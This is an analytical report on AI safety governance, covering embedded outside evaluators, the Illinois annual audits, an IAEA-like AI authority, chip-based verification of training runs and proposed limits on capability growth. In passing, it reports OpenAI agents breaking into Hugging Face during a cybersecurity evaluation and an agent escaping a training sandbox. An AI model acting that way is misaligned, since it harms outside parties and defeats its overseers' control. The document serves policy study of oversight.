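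OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a method that replays earlier user conversations, with privacy protections, with a new model before its release. For programming agents, the method simulates outside tools so that the agents' actions have no real effects. OpenAI found that the method improved its estimates of how models would behave after release and made the models less likely to recognise a test. The method is best at predicting common behaviour, and a rare attempt to do something catastrophic might not appear in any sample of past conversations.

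Apollo Research gives two further reasons why testing a finished model just before release is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its release. Many risks also depend on how the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which outsiders cannot learn by testing the model alone.

Apollo Research points to an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo says a test of the final model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Altman's proposed tests of a model "before it can be deployed" would also have come too late.

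### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outside testers have gained much better access to models since ARC's experiment. In an answer published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given early versions and final release candidates of its o3 model to outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and the American and British government institutes. For GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, OpenAI also gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning.

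Auditors' freedom to publish did not improve as much. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The result was also hard to interpret, because the model's measured ability on long software tasks depended heavily on how METR chose to score them. An auditor would have found it difficult to give a simple pass or fail.

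In September 2026 Anthropic promised outside evaluators much deeper access, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first arrangement the following month. Six METR staff would have about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, including company laptops and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

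OpenAI's version followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them published some of their terms. Apollo says six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine their developers' control. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, so their work starts well before the point at which Altman said in 2023 that he wanted tests. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

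Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a planned six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will take no payment, but OpenAI will cover the computing costs and must approve the staff involved. OpenAI will also decide whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refuses.

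Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The public could therefore learn least about the models that seem most important to examine under Apollo's argument.

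Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, but praised the choice of assessors and welcomed OpenAI's decision to act voluntarily. He hoped the pilots would lead to the fuller access Altman had pledged. Transluce expects a more complete assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

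*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors made them public. This delay is normal practice for software flaws and protects users from criminals who would exploit the flaws. A licensing authority, however, would need to see the findings immediately, even if the public had to wait.

Both companies now use outside experts, as Altman asked, and let them publish within limits. Neither arrangement has the pass marks he described or an authority that must act on the findings. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to "confirm or provide additional evidence" for safety claims, a more modest role than Altman gave auditors in 2023. If METR or Apollo concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, the company could still release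 it, though it would have to explain its decision to the public.

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, almost five years after Altman's testimony.

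A company can end the voluntary arrangements or narrow their terms, and the duty addresses that weakness. But SB 315, like the California and New York laws, relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports rather than licences. An auditor can check a developer's conduct, but the state has not set the dangerous-capability tests that Altman wanted models to pass before release.

Another difference is that Altman wanted each model assessed before its release, while Illinois wants each developer audited every year. A yearly audit is better suited to checking security, monitoring and the handling of incidents, which a test of a single model would miss. But the leading developers release new models every few months, so several could reach the public between audits.

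## An international authority modelled on the IAEA

A yearly audit required by Illinois or a US federal licence would not apply to a developer that trained and sold its models entirely abroad. OpenAI addressed this problem in its superintelligence post of 22 May 2023, but only for systems far more capable than those of the time. It wrote that the world would probably "eventually need something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence.

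The authority would have power over any effort above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as compute. It could inspect a developer's systems, require audits and test for compliance with safety standards. It could also restrict "degrees of deployment and levels of security", which presumably means deciding how widely a developer could release a system and how well it had to protect the system from theft. The proposal's list of powers ends with "etc.", so it is not complete.

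They did not mention a power to stop a training run. An authority that could restrict deployment could presumably ban it, but a superintelligence might be dangerous inside its developer's data centre before deployment. Elsewhere in the post, they suggested that the new organisation might back a yearly limit on the growth of AI capability. They did not say who would write the safety standards, how member states would vote, or what would happen to a country that refused to let inspectors in.

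OpenAI wanted the authority to focus on existential risk and leave other matters to individual countries, "such as defining what an AI should be allowed to say". This makes the proposal easier to accept for governments with very different views on free speech. But the two areas overlap. For example, an authority concerned with existential risk would want models to refuse to explain how to make a pathogen, which is a rule about what an AI may say.

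The authority would come last in a sequence. Companies would first voluntarily adopt parts of what it might one day require, and individual countries would then implement them. OpenAI gave no dates and did not say what should prompt the move from one step to the next. The sequence would give companies early influence over the rules, because the authority would inherit practices they had designed.

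### What Altman said in Washington and Abu Dhabi

Altman had raised the idea at the Senate hearing six days earlier. Senator Durbin pointed out that even a great American agency would have no power over AI from outside the United States, and asked how an international authority could regulate everyone fairly. Marcus did not think he was qualified to answer, but he expected companies to support a global body because they would not want to train a separate model for each of 190 countries.

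Altman was more confident. According to the transcript Hendrix published, he said that the US "should lead here and do things first", but that only something global would be effective. He admitted that this sounded naive and cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought it could work because few chips were good enough to train the best models and the US had power over the companies involved, so it could set standards that other countries would have to join.

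Senator Graham later told Altman that no world organisation would succeed without doing something about China. Altman answered that it "doesn't necessarily have to be a world organization", as long as some set of standards or controls had global effect. This is much looser than the post's proposal. The IAEA has member states, a governing board and its own inspectors, whereas the arrangement Altman described could consist of American rules that other countries accept in order to buy American-designed chips. Such pressure works best on countries that cannot make good chips themselves, and it gives them a reason to develop their own.

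On 6 June Altman repeated the comparison in Abu Dhabi, during a world tour. Euronews' *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for an international agency* (2023), a report by the Associated Press, quotes him describing the IAEA as an example of the world agreeing to put guard rails on a "very dangerous technology". He added that AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". He hoped that the United Arab Emirates could "play a real role", which suggests that he wanted more than an American-led group. But he proposed no powers for the agency beyond those in the post, and neither of the submissions that he and OpenAI made to the US government later that month mentions an international body.

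### How the IAEA works

President Eisenhower proposed an atomic energy agency to the United Nations in 1953, and the IAEA's statute came into force in July 1957. Under the statute, the agency helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and in return it checks that they do not use that help for military purposes.

IAEA inspectors can enter a country's nuclear plants only if the country has signed a safeguards agreement; joining the agency is not enough. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to sign an agreement covering all their nuclear material.

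The state declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where, keeps accounts of the material, and reports each change. IAEA inspectors then check these accounts. They count and weigh items, take measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They are looking for a shortfall big enough to matter, which the agency sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Either amount is roughly what a country would need for a first bomb.

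For decades inspectors looked mainly at what states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had visited regularly. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can choose to sign. It requires the state to report more, for instance about uranium mines and the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take samples from surfaces, soil and water. About 140 states have brought it into force.

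If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's 35-country Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto such a measure. The board reported Iran in 2006, and the council demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium. Iran did not stop, even after the council imposed sanctions.

National regulators, not the IAEA, license nuclear reactors and order them to shut down. One of them, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, was Graham's model for an American AI agency. The IAEA publishes safety standards, which are mostly advisory, and sends experts to review a plant when a government invites them. Its statute lets it approve reactor designs only for projects it assists or when the countries involved ask it to. At Zaporizhzhia, the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russian forces seized in March 2022, IAEA staff could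 report damage and urge precautions but could not give the operator orders.

OpenAI described a much stronger body than the IAEA. The IAEA carries out inspections, but it has no equivalent of the proposed power to restrict deployment, which would be like deciding how many reactors a country could run. The authority would also deal with "any effort" above the threshold, which seems to mean companies and laboratories, while the IAEA makes its agreements with states. It would be closer to a nuclear regulator with worldwide jurisdiction, which has never existed.

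The IAEA has a mixed record, as Quartz pointed out the same month, even though its powers are weaker than those OpenAI proposed for the AI authority. North Korea left the agency in 1994, later expelled its inspectors and tested its first bomb in 2006. In 2019 the agency's head said that budget cuts and the spread of nuclear technology were making it hard to keep up with inspections. OpenAI did not say who would pay for the AI authority.

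### Where the nuclear analogy holds

One important similarity between AI chips and fissile material is that very few organisations can make them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), published two months before the hearing, argues that governments could therefore follow advanced chips from the few places that produce them. Shavit, then at Harvard, later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*.

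But an inspector can learn less from finding an AI chip than from finding plutonium. Plutonium gives off measurable radiation, and nobody outside the nuclear industry needs much of it for peaceful purposes. The same AI chip can be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or simulate the climate. Shavit compares AI training with uranium enrichment, where centrifuges that make reactor fuel can also make bomb material if their owner runs them longer and connects them differently. Inspectors can measure the uranium that comes out of a centrifuge plant, but they can learn almost nothing about the model inside a data centre by looking at the building from outside.

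OpenAI also wanted to track energy use, which it thought "could go a long way" towards making the idea workable. A rough calculation supports this up to a point. Take a training run of 10²⁶ operations on Nvidia H100 chips, each working at 40 per cent of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second and drawing about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. The run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

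or about 69 million chip-hours. Spread over 90 days, that takes some 32,000 chips and 45 megawatts, as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes use. An electricity company would certainly notice a new customer of that size. But it could not tell whether the customer was training a model or running an ordinary cloud business, and newer chips do the same work with less power.

The comparison with nuclear material is weakest for the finished model, because copying its weights leaves the original in place and no inventory shows a loss. A theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium would leave the stock 8 kilograms short. Shavit acknowledges that people could copy the weights of an illegally trained model without detection and run them on consumer hardware, and his method does not try to prevent this. An international authority's power over security levels is therefore more important than it first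 appears, because inspectors cannot trace a stolen model as they might trace stolen uranium.

Secret training would be the equivalent of Iraq's undeclared programme. A government could hide a data centre, or declare one and lie about what it was doing there. Chips bought before any agreement would make this easier. Shavit notes that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the security features his method needs, and that governments may be unable to find them. Better algorithms also let developers build the same model with fewer chips each year, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not fall.

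The IAEA's access to countries may be the hardest part to copy. The treaty behind most of its inspections exempts the five states that already had nuclear weapons in 1967, including the United States and China. These five states accept inspections only at civilian sites they offer. The United States and China are also home to nearly all the leading AI developers. OpenAI's proposal would require both countries to accept inspections of some of their most valuable technology, on terms they refused for their nuclear programmes.

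Rival states might accept inspections of each other more readily than inspections by a world body. Shavit cites the START treaties, under which Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in return for knowing that the US was keeping the same limits. The example is weaker now, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia suspended its participation in the last of the treaties in 2023. It still shows that rivals can agree to intrusive checks when both see an advantage.

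### Shavit's method for checking training runs

Shavit set out to give inspectors a way to find a forbidden training run without seeing a company's data or models.

1. Governments record who owns each advanced AI chip, starting at the factory.
2. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the model in its memory, at random moments. It also computes a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint of that copy, and stores the hash where inspectors can find it and the owner cannot alter it.
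3. The developer keeps a full record of each training run: the data, the settings and regular copies of the model.
4. Inspectors pick chips at random, either visiting the data centre or having the chips sent to a neutral site. They check the serial number, look for tampering and read the stored hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce a training record that would have led to that exact copy. The two sides test the record together, for instance by repeating small parts of the run.
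6. Once inspectors trust the record, they check it against the rules. The rules could limit total compute, ban certain training data, or set a maximum score on a test of dangerous abilities.

A company's refusal to cooperate would be treated as a sign of guilt, like refusing a financial audit.

Shavit also calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each able to perform 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the agreement forbids unapproved runs of 10²⁵ operations. A developer that completes such a run in 30 days needs at least 1,300 chips, or about one in 7,800. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, 95 per cent of the chips in the run will have saved at least one. A chip chosen at random therefore holds evidence of the run with probability *q*, about one in 8,200. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one such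 chip, inspectors need to check

*n* = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − *q*) ≈ 19,000 chips a month

or roughly 230,000 a year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, which gives about 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

The number of checks depends heavily on the size of training run that inspectors want to catch. With 10 million H100s in the world, finding a run the size of GPT-3's would take about 2.4 million checks a year, but finding one of 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations would take only 58. This supports OpenAI's decision to limit the authority to superintelligence, since a high threshold needs few inspectors. If the threshold stayed fixed and the world had ten times as many chips of the same speed, inspectors would need to check ten times as many of them.

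Shavit made clear that the method was only a design. Nobody had proved that a convincing training record was impossible to forge. Software on the chip could contain a hidden way to turn off the recording, especially if a government controlled the chipmaker. Chips used for scientific work unrelated to AI would need an exemption, which an owner could falsely claim. The calculation guarantees detection only for runs at least twice the limit, because a copy saved before a run reaches the limit does not prove a violation.

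### What inspectors could do in 2026

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues separate checks on declared uses of chips from the search for undeclared ones, a distinction similar to the one between the IAEA's original safeguards and the Additional Protocol. They describe six kinds of evidence, each of which could in principle confirm compliance on its own.

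Three of the six depend on people. Governments could protect and reward whistleblowers, interview staff, and use their intelligence services. These methods need little new technology, and Baker and colleagues think they could provide some assurance fairly soon. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A training run with thousands of chips involves a lot of staff, but a government may be able to keep them quiet by threatening their families.

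The other three depend on equipment: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress. They found a plausible answer to every practical difficulty they identified, but engineers had not yet built or seriously tested much of the technology.

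By 2026 some of that testing had begun, on a small scale. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measured the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip during training, ordinary use and work unrelated to AI, including cases where training was hidden inside declared ordinary use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips, so that inspectors could check the owner's account against the record. This work is still far from a system that both the US and Chinese governments would trust.

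Ordinary inspections are much closer to use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates visits to data centres as possible with existing means, although they need many staff and cannot show what happens in between. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included on-site inspectors, and six included challenge inspections, which one side can demand when it suspects cheating. Only four relied on checks built into the chips.

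Export controls could provide a trial for international verification. The US already restricts sales of advanced chips and wants to know where they end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests methods including video tours in which an auditor tells someone at the data centre where to point the camera. The same methods could later support an international agreement, though someone would still have to act on any violations they detected.

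These methods mostly show which chips exist and what they are doing. OpenAI also wanted its authority to test systems against safety standards. For those tests, inspectors need to know that the model they are testing is the one the developer trained and intends to use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats the authenticity of such tests as a separate goal from locating chips or ruling out large training runs. Baker and colleagues also point out that confirming that everyone has followed a technical rule does not prove that the rule makes anyone safer. An international authority would have the same trouble setting a pass mark as the American agency Altman described to Kennedy.

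Making the checks too powerful is also dangerous. Equipment that lets an authority see how every large data centre is used could expose trade secrets, and equipment that also lets it switch off chips would give whoever controls the equipment enormous power over other countries. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. In its post, OpenAI calls for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems but admits that it does not yet know how to design that oversight.

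### Other international bodies proposed in 2023

Speakers at the Senate hearing also raised alternatives to the IAEA model. Marcus suggested an AI safety organisation like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Senator Coons mentioned the UN's climate panel, which gives governments a shared account of the science even when they disagree about policy.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), published two months after the hearing, Lewis Ho and colleagues consider four institutions, including both of these kinds. A Commission on Frontier AI would build agreement among experts, provided that governments did not politicise it. An AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to reduce risks, but it would need access to companies' models. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set international standards, and is the most similar of the four to the authority OpenAI proposed.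 A Frontier AI Collaborative would acquire AI systems and distribute them to countries that could not otherwise get them.

Unlike the IAEA, the agency OpenAI proposed has no equivalent of the Collaborative. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed to inspections partly because they gained access to nuclear technology. OpenAI promised in its post that superintelligence would make the world much richer, but it offered nothing specific to countries that let inspectors in. Ho and colleagues suggest that a standards body and a Collaborative working together might reduce some of the rivalry that makes AI dangerous.

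Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of agency in August 2023. Their International AI Organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met an agreed minimum standard, and leave each country to regulate its own companies. Members would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries without a certificate, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips. Civil aviation has a similar system. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well countries oversee their airlines, and the US limits flights by airlines from countries that fall short.

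Certification fits what Altman told Graham better than the IAEA model does. A few large markets could start it without waiting for the whole world, and control over chips would give them the leverage he described. Governments would also not have to admit foreign inspectors to their leading laboratories. But a country could pass good laws and then not enforce them against a company it favours. The plan covers only civilian AI, so it would not apply to military projects. The import ban would also become harder to apply as more companies used AI, because almost any product might have involved an AI system at some stage.

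### The UN and Paris initiatives of 2026

Altman addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, reports that he asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and keeping human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also asked for fast reporting of incidents and secure channels for sharing them. He said companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control.

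This last demand goes further than OpenAI's 2023 post, which did not mention a condition for starting training. In other respects Altman asked for less. Countries would do the verifying under the proposals that Stanciuc and ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported. Those proposals did not include an international authority with inspectors, or any power to restrict a company's deployment.

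The American government was not interested in leading such an effort. According to ABC News, President Trump had told the UN the day before that the US "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. Altman had argued to Durbin that America could use its power over chips and companies to bring other countries into a common system, but that power is of little use for this purpose if the US does not want the system.

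In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at an AI safety summit in Barbados, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to the Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", as quoted in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also pointed to a scientific panel that the UN had already created to give all countries the same evidence, similar to the Commission that Ho and colleagues had proposed.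 Guterres cannot compel governments to act, however, and they have not accepted his one-year target.

Participants at the Barbados summit also wanted governments, businesses and charities to give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. The IAEA helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully, and they accept inspections in return. The shared chips would add a similar benefit, which OpenAI's proposal lacked, though nobody made access to them conditional on accepting inspections.

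The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, agreed on 9 November, has the advantage that states and companies have signed it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies a day after the meeting. The US, China, Google and Meta are on neither list.

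The signatories promise to create a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and share information about serious incidents. Developers also agree to be able to shut down models within their control, including during training. But the text sets no deadlines or common limit on risk. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and oversight belongs to national authorities. The signatories agree only to explore whether an international mechanism for incidents would help.

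| Power in OpenAI's 2023 post | IAEA | Altman at the UN, September 2026 | Guterres, November 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect systems | Yes, under agreements with states | Not proposed | Independent oversight, with no inspectors specified | No |
| Require audits | States must keep accounts for inspectors to check | Not proposed | Not specified | Outside evaluation where appropriate |
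| Test compliance with safety standards | Checks for military use; safety reviews by invitation | Common standards, which countries would verify | Common testing and verification | Common evaluation framework, without a pass mark |
| Restrict deployment | No | Not proposed | Not specified | Companies keep the means to shut down their own models |
| Set levels of security | Mostly advisory | Not proposed | Not specified | No common level |

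Testing has made the most progress of the powers OpenAI listed in 2023. Governments have agreed to develop common testing methods, but they have not given an international body the right to test a company's model with them. The Paris Call mostly belongs to the first step in OpenAI's sequence, in which companies act voluntarily. The European Union and a few American states have started on the second step. No government has yet proposed giving the remaining powers to an authority that could overrule it.

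## Coordination among leading developers and a limit on the pace of progress

The first proposal in OpenAI's superintelligence post of 22 May 2023 was that the leading developers should coordinate, and it suggested two ways to do so. Major governments could set up a project that many existing developers would join, or the developers could agree to limit the growth of frontier capability to "a certain rate per year". A new organisation would back that agreement, similar to the authority with inspectors that was the post's second proposal.

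Coordination was meant to keep superintelligence safe and to help society absorb it. The second purpose goes beyond anything Altman had asked of the Senate. A licensed developer could move as fast as it liked if its models passed every test, but a yearly limit would slow it down even if its models were harmless, to give schools, employers and courts time to adjust.

### The joint project and the OpenAI Charter

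OpenAI described the government project in half a sentence. It did not say who would pay for the project or own its models, or what would happen to the investors in companies that joined. The project is attractive because developers inside it would have no reason to race each other. But OpenAI suggested only that "many" efforts would join, so the project would still be racing any developer that stayed outside.

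OpenAI had made a related promise in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Altman cited the clause in his February 2023 post as one of the ways OpenAI had tied its incentives to a good outcome.

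The Charter's promise is much narrower than the joint project. It binds only OpenAI, and only when OpenAI is behind. After releasing GPT-4, OpenAI could reasonably have believed it was in the lead, in which case the clause required nothing of it. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough to deserve help. A government project would include the leading developer, and governments could start it before anyone was within two years of AGI. Unlike the 2023 post, however, the Charter does have a trigger that people could at least argue about.

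### Why a limit on compute is not enough

The growth limit first appeared in the February post, where it applied to the compute used for new models. By May it applied to capability instead, and the proposal no longer included outside review before training.

OpenAI did not explain the change from compute to capability, but there is a good reason for it. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halves about every eight months, as developers find better algorithms. That is a factor of about 2.8 a year, though the true halving time could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. Suppose developers agree to freeze their largest training runs at 10²⁶ operations. After *t* years, a run of that size is worth

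10²⁶ × 2^(12*t*/8)

operations at the starting level of efficiency. That comes to 2.8 × 10²⁶ after one year, 8 × 10²⁶ after two and 2.3 × 10²⁷ after three. Three years into a complete freeze, a developer could train a model that would have needed 23 times the limit when the freeze began.

Without a freeze, progress would be faster still. Epoch AI has put the growth of compute in frontier training runs at roughly five times a year, which together with better algorithms makes a factor of about 14. Capability tends to follow the logarithm of compute, and on that scale the freeze would leave

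ln 2.8 ÷ ln 14 ≈ 0.39

or about two-fifths of the original pace. To hold the combined growth to a doubling each year, developers would have to shrink their largest runs by 29 per cent a year. The calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate. They might improve more slowly, because researchers find better methods partly through large experiments, or faster, because a freeze would leave companies with spare chips for research.

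Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A cap at the 2023 executive order's threshold would not have restricted those models.

### How a yearly limit would work

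The developers would first need a measure of capability. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The best models have gained about 16.6 points a year on it, according to the Epoch figure that Ivanov quotes in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. Suppose developers agree to halve that rate, to 8.3 points a year, and the best model scores 160 when the agreement starts. No model could then score above 168.3 in the first year or 176.6 in the second.

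Even the choice of a "normal" rate is open to argument. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that growth in the index roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models appeared. A limit of 8.3 points would halve the later pace but would hardly have slowed anyone before then. Growth accelerated in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic, so a limit on each company's own growth would have started to slow them in different years. OpenAI's phrase "at the frontier" suggests a single ceiling for everyone, below which a developer could catch up at any speed.

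If a finished model unexpectedly scored 172 in the first year, its developer could put it aside until the ceiling reached that level, a little over five months into the second year. Meanwhile, though, the developer could secretly use it to help build the next one. A deliberate breach would need a stronger response, such as a fine or a ban on buying chips, and a group of companies has no power to impose either on a member that refuses. This is presumably why OpenAI wanted a new organisation behind the agreement.

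Verification would also be harder than for a limit on compute, because inspectors would need access to the models themselves, including unreleased ones.

OpenAI underestimated this difficulty, or at least did not apply its own reasoning to it. At the end of the same post, it argued that stopping superintelligence altogether would require "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. A yearly limit would require much of the same surveillance, because a secret project that exceeds the limit is as hard to find as one that violates a ban. But companies would have less to gain by cheating on a limit than on a ban, because they could keep selling better models every year.

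### Competition law

Rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly risk breaking the law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to competitors who agree to limit output. Public safety is a weak defence. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument and held that courts could not decide whether competition itself was good or bad, which left any such exception to Congress.

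Regulators have also acted against companies that jointly held back a technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the large American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The car makers delayed technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology that might harm it. Even so, a prosecutor would notice that an agreement to slow down also saves each company a great deal of money. European law is somewhat more willing than US law to allow an agreement whose benefits outweigh the harm to competition, if consumers get a fair share of those benefits.

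Government backing would solve much of the antitrust problem. If Congress imposed the limit, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement. Congress could also exempt an agreement from the Sherman Act. The Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Informal encouragement from an official is not enough to protect companies, but they may jointly ask the government for a limit, because American law protects lobbying.

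A government can also act against developers who refuse to join or who break their word. Each company gains by moving slightly faster than the others, and if the agreement broke competition law, no court would enforce it against a company that did so. OpenAI's post does not mention competition law, but the "backing power of a new organization" that it suggests could deal with both problems if governments created that organisation by law.

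### The Frontier Model Forum

On 26 July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary industry body focused on the safety of the most advanced models. Its members would support safety research, identify good practices and share information with each other and governments. Later that year they and several philanthropic partners created a fund of more than $10 million for outside researchers. Amazon and Meta joined the forum in 2024.

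The Forum defined frontier models as those more capable than the most advanced existing models, much as Altman had in June. But the founding companies did not agree to limit the growth of compute or capability, to merge their projects or to submit to review before training. The Forum could not inspect or punish its members. Companies can share safety research without competing any less on products, so sharing it carries much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down and requires them to give up much less.

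### The proposal of November 2026

Altman and Brockman returned to the subject on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that wanting to keep people in control was a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

They proposed two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and developers should pass each capability threshold only after "demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". In a separate post that Landymore (2026) quotes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Altman wrote that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew.

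*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Altman and Brockman did not say where the threshold should be, who would check that developers obeyed it or what would happen to any that did not. Downes thought the statement amounted to "saying there are no limits". That is too harsh if developers would in fact stop until they had the safeguards. But without a number or an outside judge, each company would decide for itself when it had to stop and when it could continue.

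| | February 2023 | May 2023 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers would limit | Growth of training compute | Growth of frontier capability | Capability relative to people |
| When they could go further | As the agreed rate allowed | Each year, by a set amount | After showing sufficient safeguards |
| Measure | Compute | None named | Perplexity suggested |
| Who would back the limit | Nobody named | A new organisation | Nobody named |
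| Number | None | None | None |

In all three versions, the most advanced developers would agree on a common limit, but none of them gives a figure. The biggest change is that the 2026 version would make further progress depend on evidence instead of the calendar. This fits better with what Altman told Senator Hawley in 2023, when he said he disliked a "calendar-clock pause". Yet the yearly limit he signed six days later also ran on the calendar. The 2026 version could also be much stricter, because a threshold could stop developers indefinitely if nobody found adequate safeguards, while a yearly limit always allows some growth.

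OpenAI has also changed its view on stopping the development of superintelligence. In 2023 it called this "unintuitively risky and difficult". In 2026, Constantin reports, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control over the future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. They also said that in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models "at a real competitive cost". They wanted shared rules so that a cautious company would not fall behind the others.

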